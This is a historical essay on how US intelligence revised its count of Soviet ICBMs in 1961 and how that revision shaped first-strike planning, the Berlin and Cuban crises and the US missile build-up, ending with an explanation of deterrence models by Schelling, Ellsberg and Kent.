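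The highest figure in the agreed range was therefore just enough to threaten SAC's bases under conditions that favoured the attacker, including near-perfect surprise. With the lowest, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities but had little hope of disarming the United States.

### Ten to twenty-five launchers

The uncertainty shrank quickly that summer. Corona returned film in June and July, and interpreters used it to identify two ICBM complexes. According to Bird and Bird, the wider coverage also showed that the suspected sites either were not ICBM sites or were in early construction.

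For the first time, the analysts could base a forecast for the next year on pictures of unfinished sites. The agencies thought a complex took 18 to 24 months to build, so most of the sites that could be ready by the end of 1962 should already have been visible as clearings, roads and rail spurs.

The Hyland panel met again in early September. Its members now included Kistiakowsky, who had thought parts of the 1958 estimate were too low. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union might have as many as 50 launch pads in use or under construction, but no more than 25 in operation. It advised that the threat from Soviet ICBMs was materially smaller than the agencies had thought, and that the missiles were not an adequate first-strike force.

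On 21 September 1961, fifteen weeks after the June estimate, the agencies approved a new estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers and did not expect the number to grow markedly in the months ahead. Even the low end was more than twice the four launchers in the later count, and Howard Stoertz notes in his 1968 review for the CIA that the agencies later lowered the figure again. But the remaining error no longer made much difference to a first-strike calculation. With the values of p that fit the February 1960 estimate, 25 missiles would hit 8 to 15 of SAC's 63 bases, and 10 missiles would hit 3 to 6.

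According to Stoertz, the agencies now concluded that Soviet leaders had decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a few first-generation missiles while developing better ones. This explanation resembled the earlier one for the missing bombers but had much better support, because analysts had evidence of both the small force and the missiles that were to replace it.

The Air Force still dissented. It expected the Soviet Union to deploy more SS-6s until the new missiles were ready, and then to build those faster and in greater numbers than the other agencies forecast. Photographs from 1961 could not disprove a forecast about construction that had not begun, but they removed the reason for believing that the Soviet Union already had a large force, a belief that had made a still larger one seem the natural next step.

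Joseph Alsop, the columnist who had warned in 1959 of 1,500 Soviet ICBMs, published the main finding in *The Washington Post* on 25 September, four days after the agencies approved the estimate. In the passage that Bird and Bird reprint, he reported that the previous maximum had been about 200 missiles, "just about enough to permit the Soviets to consider a surprise attack". He wrote that the new maximum was well under 50, not nearly enough for them to consider one.

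Alsop's figures were good, and he deserves some credit for reversing himself so plainly. His reasoning was a simplified first-strike calculation based only on the number of missiles. It left out accuracy, warning and the bombers on alert, any of which could have made an attack by 200 missiles too risky. With fewer than 50 missiles, those omissions mattered much less, because even assumptions that favoured the Soviets would leave most of SAC's bases standing. His readers learned the lower count from a leak, as they had learned many of the higher ones, and the government did not officially disclose the change until October.

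## What both sides did after the correction, 1961–1963

The agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev had met Kennedy in Vienna in June and demanded a German peace treaty by December that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". In August a wall went up between the two halves of the city. Burr (2001) recounts in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* that American officials and their allies wondered what the Soviets would do next.

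The lower count made a successful Soviet surprise attack look much less likely. It also made an American first strike look more feasible. One White House official had outlined a plan for one before the agencies approved their new estimate.

### The plan for all-out war

If Soviet forces cut off West Berlin, the United States planned to respond with ground attacks of increasing size. If those failed, the only nuclear plan available was SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. It had one list of 1,077 aiming points, including air bases, missile sites and cities in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. The forces on alert could deliver almost 1,500 weapons, and the full force about 3,400.

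The full attack would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) quotes a June 1961 Joint Chiefs of Staff report that gives the same percentage but puts the dead at 108 million out of 217 million, which is about 50 percent.

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, thought that if Soviet troops drove back three American divisions in Germany, no president would want to respond by carrying out the plan. His memorandum of 5 September 1961 went to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen 1961) described two problems with the plan.

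One was a false alarm. If SAC launched its bombers by mistake and recalled them six hours later, the planes would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. The Soviet Union might stage a feint to cause such an alarm. American leaders might also refuse to accept that an alarm was false, because recalling the bombers would leave the country weaker for several hours.

SIOP-62 was also badly suited to starting a war. An attack that large would alert the Soviets, who would launch what they could, most probably at American and European cities. Kaysen concluded, "We should be prepared to initiate general war by our own first strike". He wanted it to hit as few targets as possible, concentrate on weapons that could reach the United States, and spare Soviet civilians. The United States would then threaten Soviet cities with a large reserve force, giving Khrushchev a reason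 to leave American cities alone.

### Forty-one bombers

Kaysen ruled out missiles for the first blow. The United States would have only 189 ballistic missiles over the next eight or nine months, and they were unreliable, of uncertain accuracy and hard to time. He proposed using bombers and worked out how many it would take:

1. The essential targets were 46 home bases for Soviet bombers, 26 staging bases and at most eight ICBM sites. With two aiming points for each ICBM site, the total was 88.
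2. The staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 aiming points for the first wave.
3. About 21 of these were close enough to another for one plane to bomb both, so 41 bombers would be enough.
4. If a quarter of the planes dropped out on the way, 55 would have to enter Soviet airspace.

The bombers would cross the Soviet border at many different points, flying low, where Soviet air defences were weak. They would drop all their bombs within 15 minutes.

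| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's first strike |
|---|---|---|
| Aiming points | 1,077 | 88 |
| Soviet deaths | 54% of the population | Probably 500,000 to 1 million in the first raid |
| American deaths | At least 16 million casualties | Perhaps none if it worked completely; 5 to 13 million if a few megatons hit cities |

Of the proposal's 88 aiming points, 72 were bomber bases, although Burr describes it as a strike on the handful of Soviet ICBMs. Kaysen assumed in his damage estimates that the Soviet Union had 52 ICBMs, far more than the four in the later count for mid-1961, and bombers still carried more than three-quarters of the Soviet megatonnage. Even so, Kaysen told WGBH in 1986 that the plan was worth considering partly because American intelligence had found very few operational ICBM sites.

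The plan was weak because it had to succeed almost everywhere. The table shows how likely the first wave was to destroy all 62 aiming points, assuming each attack succeeded or failed independently. The 87 percent rate is the average assurance in SIOP-62 that a weapon would explode on its target, and the other two rates are illustrative.

| Chance of destroying each aiming point | Left, on average | Chance that none is left |
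|---|---|---|
| 87% | 8 | about 1 in 5,600 |
| 95% | 3 | 4% |
| 99% | fewer than 1 | 54% |

By Kaysen's figures, a single Bear bomber could carry four megatons, so one that survived and reached New York and Chicago could kill millions of people. Kaysen knew this and admitted that nobody could say whether Khrushchev would hold back his surviving weapons. The plan also left the missiles that threatened Western Europe for later attacks, or relied on a warning to Khrushchev not to use them.

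Timing was another difficulty. Burr reports that General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy later that month that the Soviets could launch a missile in five to ten minutes if it was fuelled and its crew was on alert, but that it could take up to three hours on routine standby. The bombs in Kaysen's raid would fall over a period of up to 15 minutes, and he had asked planners to assume that both sides were already on high alert. A Soviet crew that heard of the first explosion might therefore have had time to fire.

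### How officials received it

On 19 September Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of the memorandum that Major William Smith, an Air Force officer on Taylor's staff, had written. Taylor then sent questions to Lemnitzer, asking whether the United States could leave cities, China or Eastern Europe out of an attack, whether a limited first strike was feasible, and what a false alarm would do. The questions seem to have come from the president.

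Kennedy met General Power of SAC the next day. Power did not believe that the Soviet Union had only about 20 ICBM pads. He thought there was a risk of a Soviet surprise attack, and advised that if nuclear war became inevitable, the United States should strike first once its intelligence had found the main Soviet targets. So Power and Kaysen both considered a first strike, although Power believed the Soviets had a large hidden force and Kaysen thought their force was small. The surviving record of the meeting doesn't mention Kaysen's plan.

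Lemnitzer replied to the questions on 11 October. He defended SIOP-62 as "far better than anything previously in existence" and said that flexibility would have to wait until American forces could better survive an attack. He promised more flexibility in the next war plan. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection, which left Kennedy with no alternative to a massive attack. Lemnitzer did not object to striking first as such, because American war plans already included an option to do so on warning of a Soviet attack.

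The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) gives more weight to these earlier plans. It reports that military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on a pre-emptive strike in July 1961, and that some of them apparently expected a period of outright American missile superiority. It also traces the plans to 1957 and attributes them to a growing American lead in land-based missiles. That explanation can't be right for 1957, because neither country had an operational ICBM then.

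Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and adviser, and Marcus Raskin, a White House staff member, criticized the study. One objection was that writing a plan is the first step towards using it. Kaysen saw some merit in this, but answered that a president whose only plan is enormous may end up ordering an enormous attack. He also insisted that he and his collaborator, Harry Rowen of the Defense Department, had wanted to see what a smaller plan looked like and had not thought it should be carried out. By 1986 he was no longer sure there was any sensible way to fight a small nuclear war.

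Both arguments have some force, but Kaysen went further in the memorandum than he later suggested. He wrote that the United States "may well wish to assume the initiative" after a major defeat in Europe. The true count persuaded no one to attack, but it made an attack plausible enough for a serious official to calculate. That would have been much harder if Washington had still believed that the Soviet Union had 150 missiles.

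### Telling Moscow

Kennedy's advisers also had to decide whether to tell Khrushchev that they knew how few missiles he had. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, Khrushchev had been using his supposed missiles to put pressure on the West over Berlin, and exposing the bluff might stop him. But it might also frighten the Soviets into a rapid build-up, and it would reveal how good American intelligence had become.

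On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, addressed a group of business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric recalled that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had drafted parts of the speech, McNamara had worked on it and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had made changes. Kennedy read it in advance.

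Gilpatric remembered that the administration wanted the speech to convince the Soviet Union that it was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade its European allies to build up their conventional forces. Allies who believed that the United States was behind in missiles might doubt its promises to defend them. Gilpatric left for Europe right after the speech and found that it made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier.

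Time's *Our Real Strength* prints long extracts from Gilpatric's speech. He listed 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers that could reach the Soviet Union by refuelling in the air, and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles of all kinds. He said that after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could still strike back with a force "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first". This was a better comparison than the missile totals that had dominated the 1960 campaign, because it considered which forces would survive an attack.

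Gilpatric said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Americans had to accept "the Kremlin's boasts", but he did not say how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had. According to Weapons and Warfare, American officials showed NATO allies photographs in briefings that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was almost certain to hear about.

The speech might have reassured Americans more than Soviets. To an American, it meant that no Soviet attack could disarm the United States. A Soviet general could also infer that Washington knew the Soviet force was small, and perhaps knew where it was. According to the JFK Library, the historian Tim Naftali concluded from Soviet documents that Moscow was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States and feared an American attack. If so, the speech ruled out a goal that Soviet leaders were not pursuing and confirmed their fear of attack.

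### The Soviet answer

Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, replied two days later at a Communist Party congress in Moscow. He called the speech petty and said that it did not frighten the Soviet Union. He claimed that American warheads had yields of only five megatons, while Soviet warheads ranged from 20 to 100. Malinovsky also told the congress that the Soviet Union had solved the problem of destroying missiles in flight. According to the CIA, Soviet leaders had made no such claim in 1960, and many repeated it over the next two years.

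Once the number of their missiles no longer impressed Washington, the Soviets boasted instead about the size of their warheads and about defences that Americans could not easily check. At the end of the month they exploded a 50-megaton bomb, too heavy for any of their rockets. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so it was not a reply to him.

In the same speech of 17 October, Khrushchev dropped his deadline for a German treaty. Gilpatric spoke four days later, so his speech cannot have caused the retreat. Khrushchev may have known by then that the bluff was failing, because Joseph Alsop's column had given the lower missile figures in September. Burr offers the simpler explanation that Khrushchev saw the West would not give way and was uneasy about the danger of war.

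Khrushchev still cited missile numbers at times. Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Talks Tough* reports that he told East German ironworkers in January 1963 that the Soviet Union had set up 80 missiles, "probably even 120", against the United States. By the later count, the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. Its force had begun to catch up with earlier claims about its size, and the figure of 80 was at most a modest exaggeration.

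### Missiles in Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed putting medium-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. The History and Public Policy Program says the Presidium, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, took two meetings and four days to agree. An American U-2 found the launch sites in October. After the United States blockaded Cuba, Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

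Some historians think missile weakness drove Khrushchev's decision. *Serhii Plokhy details that Khrushchev's decision was driven by the USSR*, Audioboom's summary of an interview with the historian, reports his view that the Soviet Union had only five or six ICBMs able to hit the United States and wanted to balance the American Minuteman. Plokhy drew on newly available KGB records. His number is much lower than the 38 launchers in the American count for mid-1962, perhaps because he excluded launchers that were not fully ready, but the Soviet Union was far behind by either count.

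In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok use newly released Soviet party and military documents to trace the Cuban missile operation to Khrushchev's fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro, and to his resentment of American assertiveness in Europe. A copy of the essay posted by Vandenbroeck includes Khrushchev's statement on 22 October 1962, while the missiles were still in Cuba, that the aim was to deter an attack on the island. The statement is useful as contemporary evidence, but Khrushchev had good reason that day to describe the operation as defensive.

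Khrushchev later gave both explanations. According to The Moscow Times' *How JFK Beat Khrushchev in Cuban Missile Crisis*, he wanted to prevent an invasion of Cuba and to give the Americans a taste of their own medicine.

One argument against the view that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba only to defend it is that there were easier ways to do so. Latin American Studies' *Mikoyan talks* prints a conversation from the Gorbachev years in which a speaker, probably Castro, says that six regiments of Soviet troops would have been enough, because the Americans would never have dared to attack them. He also takes it for granted that Khrushchev was "pursuing strategic goals".

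This argument assumes that Khrushchev chose his means carefully, and the Soviet documents suggest that he did not. Radchenko and Zubok describe how a commander who knew little about missiles assured him that palm trees would hide them. Officers who surveyed the sites found that the trees stood 40 to 50 feet apart and covered a sixteenth of the ground, but Khrushchev apparently never learned this. Since he went ahead on such advice, he could also have sent missiles to protect an ally without asking whether infantry would be enough.

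The missiles' effect on a Soviet attack is easier to calculate. Khrushchev later said he had withdrawn 40. Added to 38 ICBMs, they would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could hit the United States. If all of them had performed within the range of performance the CIA assumed in February 1960, and SAC had still had 63 bases, an attack would have hit 23 to 42 bases instead of 12 to 23. It would also have given less warning. American bombers in the air and Polaris submarines at sea would still have survived.

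According to Prologue Magazine, McNamara told Kennedy's advisers that the Soviet missiles in Cuba did "not at all" alter the strategic balance, while the Joint Chiefs thought they did. McNamara was right that the United States could still retaliate. The Chiefs were also partly right, because twice as many missiles could do much more damage. The change would have looked even larger from Moscow, because a country with so few missiles gains much more security from each extra one.

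Khrushchev had known for years that his nuclear forces were weaker than America's. He learned from the October 1961 speech that Washington knew this too, and because the speech was public, a few real missiles near Florida became more valuable to him than more boasts. Exposure is therefore a plausible cause of his decision to send missiles to Cuba seven months later, but the archival accounts give much better evidence that the weakness itself and fear of an invasion influenced him than that the speech did. He probably acted in Cuba because of the threat to Castro, and his shortage of ICBMs helps explain why he sent nuclear missiles as well as troops.

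### Why the American build-up went on

The administration settled the size of its missile force in November 1961, two months after the agencies had lowered their estimate. By then its leaders had known for months that the United States was ahead. Gilpatric told WGBH that he and McNamara had concluded by February or March that the gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off".

| | Minuteman missiles | Polaris submarines, with 16 missiles each |
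|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's plan, March 1961 | Twice the production capacity | 29 |
| Air Force request | Several thousand, later 2,000 | – |
| McNamara's proposal, as Kaysen recalled it | 1,000 | 36 |
| Kaysen and other White House staff | 500 to 600 | 18 to 24 |
| Final force | 1,000 | 41 |

The final Polaris force carried 656 missiles. Accounts of the Minuteman decision differ slightly. Gilpatric and Kaysen remembered a recommendation of 1,000 missiles. Weapons and Warfare says the November meeting set the number of ICBMs at 1,200 and the government cut it to 1,000 in 1963.

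McNamara's staff began by asking how many weapons had to survive a Soviet attack for the threat of retaliation to deter any rational leader. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara defined the requirement as being able to absorb a full attack and still destroy the aggressor as a functioning society. Nobody could say what share of the population or industry would have to be destroyed to meet that definition, and Kaysen called the choice of a level somewhat arbitrary.

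Alain Enthoven, one of McNamara's analysts, looked for the point where extra weapons would add little destruction. The Soviet Union had relatively few large cities, so the first weapons would do most of the damage, and eventually ten percent more weapons might add only one percent more destruction. Enthoven called this "the flat of the curve". Kaysen replied that the curve never becomes completely flat, so someone still had to decide when the extra destruction was too small to justify buying more weapons. He and Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the proposed numbers were about twice as high as they should have been.

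The Soviet missile count had little effect on this part of the calculation, which mostly concerned Soviet cities. It mattered more for what officials called damage limitation, which meant destroying Soviet weapons before they could be used. Each Soviet missile site was another target, so the lower estimate should have reduced the American requirement, but the Air Force had not accepted it. Kaysen said the Air Force also added a wide safety margin at every step, to the number of targets, the missiles needed for each and the weapons needed to suppress air defences. Because such margins multiply, three margins of 50 percent more than triple the final number. Kaysen recalled Air Force figures "perhaps as big as ten thousand".

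The Air Force fought hard for its numbers. In September 1961 General LeMay, by then its chief of staff, objected in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS* (LeMay, 1961) that McNamara's cuts to the services' recommendations were not justified. Gilpatric thought the Air Force was partly worried about the Navy getting ahead of it with Polaris. When Arthur Goldberg, the Secretary of Labor, went to settle strikes at the missile sites, Air Force officers persuaded him to take their case directly to Kennedy, who ignored it.

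According to Weapons and Warfare, the November figure was half what the Air Force wanted and about 50 percent more than McNamara and Kennedy thought justified. They considered it the lowest number they could defend politically. Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap, and Democrats in Congress had repeated the charge. In early 1962 he blamed members of Congress who wanted a larger force, and admitted, "I don't think such sentiments can be rationally defended, but there it is."

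McNamara gave a more strategic reason in 1967. He said the Soviet Union had few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and the United States had to insure against that before it knew what the Soviets would do. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large a force. This was a serious argument, because missile sites took years to build. But it doesn't explain why the government had to commit to 1,000 missiles so early, when satellites could now show new Soviet sites long before crews finished them.

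The false estimate was one cause of the build-up, but it can't explain all of it. Even Kaysen, who was convinced that the United States was far ahead, would have accepted about 800 to 1,000 Minuteman and Polaris missiles in all, roughly ten times the number of Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963. The final total was 1,656. If the government would have chosen Kaysen's numbers without the missile gap, the gap accounts for about half of the force. This is probably an upper limit, since the Air Force would have asked for more missiles than the Navy whatever the Soviet Union had.

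By November 1961 the error was also affecting policy indirectly. McNamara and Kennedy no longer believed the old count, but they had to deal with the expectations it had created in Congress and the Air Force, and with the production capacity Kennedy had requested in the spring. Kaysen warned at the time that a force based on an exaggerated estimate might encourage the Soviets to build more.

### When the estimates ran low

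The Soviet Union did build more, and by about 1970 it had overtaken the United States in ICBMs. American analysts had not expected this, and their forecasts were too low through much of the 1960s. In a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, Albert Wohlstetter compared years of official forecasts with the forces the Soviet Union later deployed. In most cases, even the top of the forecast range was below the true number. He used this to argue against the common belief that American overestimates drove the arms race.

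Analysts' experience in the 1950s had not prepared them for this error. They had assumed then that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to disarm SAC. In the 1960s many assumed that it would settle for a smaller force than the American one, again putting too much trust in a judgment about Soviet aims.

In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let a group of outside critics known as Team B write a competing estimate. The group was right that earlier forecasts had been too low, but it overcorrected. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice as many as it actually had. The group also found no evidence that the Soviets had a new method of detecting submarines that didn't rely on sound, but suggested they might have deployed one anyway.

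Forecasts of missile warheads were also too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) cites intelligence projections of up to 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than half that many.

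## Deterrence theory when each side misjudges the other's forces

American forecasts of Soviet forces were mostly too high in the 1950s and often too low in the 1960s. In deterrence theory, the high forecasts were not necessarily the more dangerous, even though they frightened people. A government that overestimates its enemy has more to fear from an attack, but it also has less to gain from launching one.

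### The burglar downstairs

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling introduced the problem of surprise attack with the story of a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may still shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Schelling had already worked on the problem in a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. He wanted to know whether a small temptation to attack could grow, through each side's fear of the other's fear, until two rational governments fought a war that neither wanted.

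He first tried giving each layer of suspicion its own probability: the chance that the burglar really wants to shoot, the chance that he thinks the householder does, and so on. He abandoned this because each probability was a separate guess, unconnected to the others, and nobody could guess very many of them.

He then tried a simpler model. Two players both prefer peace, which is worth 1 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5, suffering one is worth −0.5, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each player also has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through madness, misjudgment or accident, and both players know both chances.

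If that chance is 20 percent on each side, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both players wait and their fear of each other adds nothing to the original risk. If one player's chance is 80 percent, the other does better by attacking in self-defence, and the first player, knowing this, attacks too. With these payoffs, the risk of war stays at its original level until the chance passes 50 percent, when war becomes certain.

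Schelling looked for a gradual build-up of fear but did not find one, at least between players who know the basic risks and know that the other knows them. Neither condition held during the missile gap. American officials did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had or what it wanted them for, and Soviet leaders could only guess what the Americans believed.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied a case closer to this one, in which neither player knows how willing the other is to arm. Almost every player would prefer that nobody armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few always arm, and under some conditions those few are enough to make an arms race certain. A player who is nearly indifferent between arming and not arming will arm for fear of meeting one of them. This gives a slightly more peaceful player a reason to arm, and the same reasoning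 then applies to still more peaceful players. If the players who always arm are rare enough, talking beforehand can make the race very unlikely. The model is about buying weapons rather than using them, but its players develop the growing fear that Schelling's informed players avoided.

### Seagulls on the radar

Schelling did find a spiral when he added an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. With the same equipment, a commander can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If the danger of attack rises, he will sensibly act on weaker evidence, which makes him more likely to start a war by mistake. The enemy sees this danger and adjusts its own warning system in the same way.

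How far the spiral goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack rises by half a percentage point for every extra point of danger from the other. An initial rise of one point then grows to 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.3 points. If each side reacts by 0.9 points instead, the rise grows to more than five points. If each side reacts by a full point, the spiral never stops in this model.

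An inflated count contributes to this process even if the president has no thought of attacking. An officer who believes the Soviet Union has four missiles can wait to see what an ambiguous radar signal turns out to be, but one who believes it has 200 has to take the signal very seriously, because waiting could mean losing most of the bomber force.

Schelling concluded that a country can gain by improving its enemy's warning system, or even paying for it, and by making its own forces visibly worse at surprise attack. He admired Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection partly because it would have let each side see that the other was not preparing to attack.

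### A threshold for striking first

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), by Daniel Ellsberg of RAND, models the decision to attack in a way that makes the role of the missile count easier to see. Ellsberg compared three outcomes for a government: no war, a war in which it strikes first, and a war in which the enemy does. From these he calculated a "critical risk", the chance of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting.

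The formula is simple if peace costs nothing. Call the loss when striking first L1, the loss when struck first L2, and the believed chance of an enemy attack q. A government that waits expects to lose q × L2. One that strikes loses L1, whatever the enemy had planned. Striking first therefore looks better only if

q > L1 / L2

In this illustrative example, an enemy has N soft missiles and could spread them as evenly as possible over 25 cities. Each missile has a 0.6 chance of destroying a city, and a first strike against the missiles would destroy 90 percent of them. With 50 missiles, the enemy could aim two at each city and destroy 21 cities on average. The five missiles left after a first strike would destroy three on average. The threshold is therefore 3/21, or about 0.14.

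| Enemy missiles (N) | Cities lost if struck first (L2) | Cities lost if striking first (L1) | L1/L2 | Threshold if starting a war costs as much as two more cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 21 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 25 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

L1/L2 stays constant up to 25 missiles because both losses grow in proportion to the force. Beyond that, the enemy begins to run out of cities to hit. Going from 50 missiles to 200 adds only four cities to L2 but nine to L1, so striking first becomes much less advantageous.

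The rule covers only the government's own cities, so an enemy with four missiles is as tempting a target as one with ten. The last column adds a fixed penalty for the other consequences of starting a nuclear war, such as fighting in Europe or the loss of allies. With that penalty included, an enemy with four missiles is hardly worth attacking because it threatens too little, and the most tempting target in the table is the force of 50.

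The rule also assumes that peace brings no loss. If it does bring one, such as a defeat over Berlin, one has to subtract that loss from both L1 and L2. A defeat as bad as losing two cities would cut the threshold for 50 missiles from 0.14 to about 0.05. The rule further assumes that a first strike always arrives before the enemy's attack has left. If it has only an even chance of doing so, and otherwise saves nothing, the threshold for 50 missiles rises from 0.14 to 0.25.

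The share of missiles destroyed matters even more than the number. If a first strike destroyed 99 percent of 200 missiles, the threshold would be 0.05, but if it destroyed only half, the threshold would be 0.97 and almost no amount of fear could justify attacking. A government that knows how many missiles the enemy has, but not where they are, is closer to the second case.

### Which effect of a high count wins

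Governments act on the counts they believe, so the two sides can calculate different thresholds for a first strike from the same forces. Suppose the Soviet Union has ten missiles and Washington credits it with 200. An American president would need to think a Soviet attack about 48 percent likely before striking first. A Soviet leader who assumes that Washington knows the true count would put the American threshold at 10 percent. He would fear an American attack far more than the American calculation justifies, and that fear could push him closer to striking first himself. If he believes his bluff has worked, he has less reason for fear and may take more risks.

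A high count raises the threshold for the side making the estimate, but it usually also raises that side's believed chance of attack. The second effect outweighs the first only if the believed chance of attack grows by a larger factor than the threshold. In the example, the threshold grows by a factor of about 3.4 when the count rises from 50 missiles to 200.

| Believed chance of attack by 50 missiles | Believed chance of attack by 200 missiles | Decision at 50 | Decision at 200 | Effect of the higher count |
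|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Wait | Wait | Makes striking first less tempting |
| 5% | 30% | Wait | Wait | Makes it more tempting, but not enough |
| 10% | 50% | Wait | Strike | Causes an attack |
| 20% | 30% | Strike | Wait | Prevents an attack |

The calming effect should be stronger if the fear comes mainly from a political quarrel, because the chance of attack depends little on the number of missiles. It should also be stronger if the defender's forces are safe from attack. For example, if most American weapons were in submarines at sea, more Soviet missiles would not make an attack much more attractive.

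Soft bases reverse this. With the better of the two missiles in the February 1960 estimate, 50 Soviet missiles would have left about 33 of SAC's 63 bases intact, and 200 would have left three. An American official who believed the Soviets had 200 had good reason to think an attack many times more likely than did an official who believed they had 50. Fear also has the larger effect when the numbers are small, because the threshold is the same for four missiles as for 25, so nothing offsets even a slight rise in fear.

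A less obvious danger is a low count, which makes a first strike look safer than it is. A president who believes the Soviets have ten missiles expects to lose fewer than one city if he strikes first. If they have 50 and he attacks only the ten he knows about, 41 survive on average and destroy about 19 cities. The first strike in the 1961 Kaysen memorandum carried the same risk.

Overestimating an opponent's forces tends to cause accidental wars and expensive build-ups, while underestimating them tends to cause overconfident attacks. An overestimate is probably the safer error if a government protects its own forces and its warning systems rarely give false alarms. In the late 1950s the United States had protected little of its bomber force, so its overestimate of Soviet forces was more dangerous than it needed to be.

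Ellsberg wanted planners to judge new weapons by their effect on both sides' thresholds. His example was putting unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike more effective, giving the Soviet Union more reason to expect one and to strike first itself. Submarines and hardened missiles avoid this problem because they mainly increase the force that would survive an attack. The Soviet missiles in Cuba had much the same fault as the American missiles in Europe.

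### An index of first-strike stability

American officials had looked for a way to measure such effects while the missile gap was at its height. *Stability*, a top-secret paper from October 1958, used a mathematical model of surprise and retaliatory missile attacks to evaluate arms inspection proposals.

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND (not Sherman Kent of the Board of National Estimates), later combined both sides' incentives in a single number, which he and David Thaler published in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* in 1989. They defined first-strike stability as a condition in which neither superpower sees the other as motivated by its nuclear force posture to strike first in a crisis. In his 2008 RAND memoir, Glenn Kent distinguished this from the broader idea of crisis stability, which also depends on stress, bad information and misread intentions, factors he did not think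 anyone could quantify.

The calculation works in four steps:

1. The attacker goes after the enemy's nuclear forces, beginning with the targets where each warhead destroys the most weapons. Submarines in port come first, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos.
2. Each side uses its remaining weapons against what the other values, including its people, war industry and leaders. Returns diminish here as well. Glenn Kent and Thaler estimated that 2,000 weapons would damage about 80 percent of what the United States valued, but only about 55 percent of what the Soviet Union did, because Soviet targets were more spread out.
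3. Each side's cost is the share of its own value destroyed, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value left undamaged. If both lose 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79. The weight of 0.3 is a judgment that governments care much more about protecting themselves than about hurting the enemy.
4. For each side, the cost of striking first is divided by the cost of striking second. Multiplying the two ratios gives the index.

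An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, and an index of 0 means that at least one side could strike first at no cost. Each ratio equals Ellsberg's critical risk when losses are measured as costs and peace has a cost of zero. Glenn Kent reasoned in the same way, calculating the cost of waiting as the cost of going second multiplied by the chance of having to go second.

The real balance in 1961 may have been less stable on this index than the imaginary one, because the United States came closer to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. The index is the product of two ratios, neither above 1, so it cannot be larger than the smaller ratio. If one ignores the term for damage to the enemy and uses the illustrative figures above, four Soviet missiles give an American ratio of 0.10, so the index is at most 0.10. Two hundred missiles give an American ratio of 0.48, and the index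 is then above 0.10 unless the Soviet ratio is below about 0.2. These figures leave out bombers, which would have made an American attack much less attractive.

Washington could not have calculated that result at the time because it did not know the true count. Although the definition refers to what each side perceives, the index is calculated from a single set of forces. To predict what two misinformed governments will do, an analyst has to calculate it twice, once using each side's beliefs about the forces. Glenn Kent mostly used it to compare alternative forces, which is safer than drawing strong conclusions from any one value.

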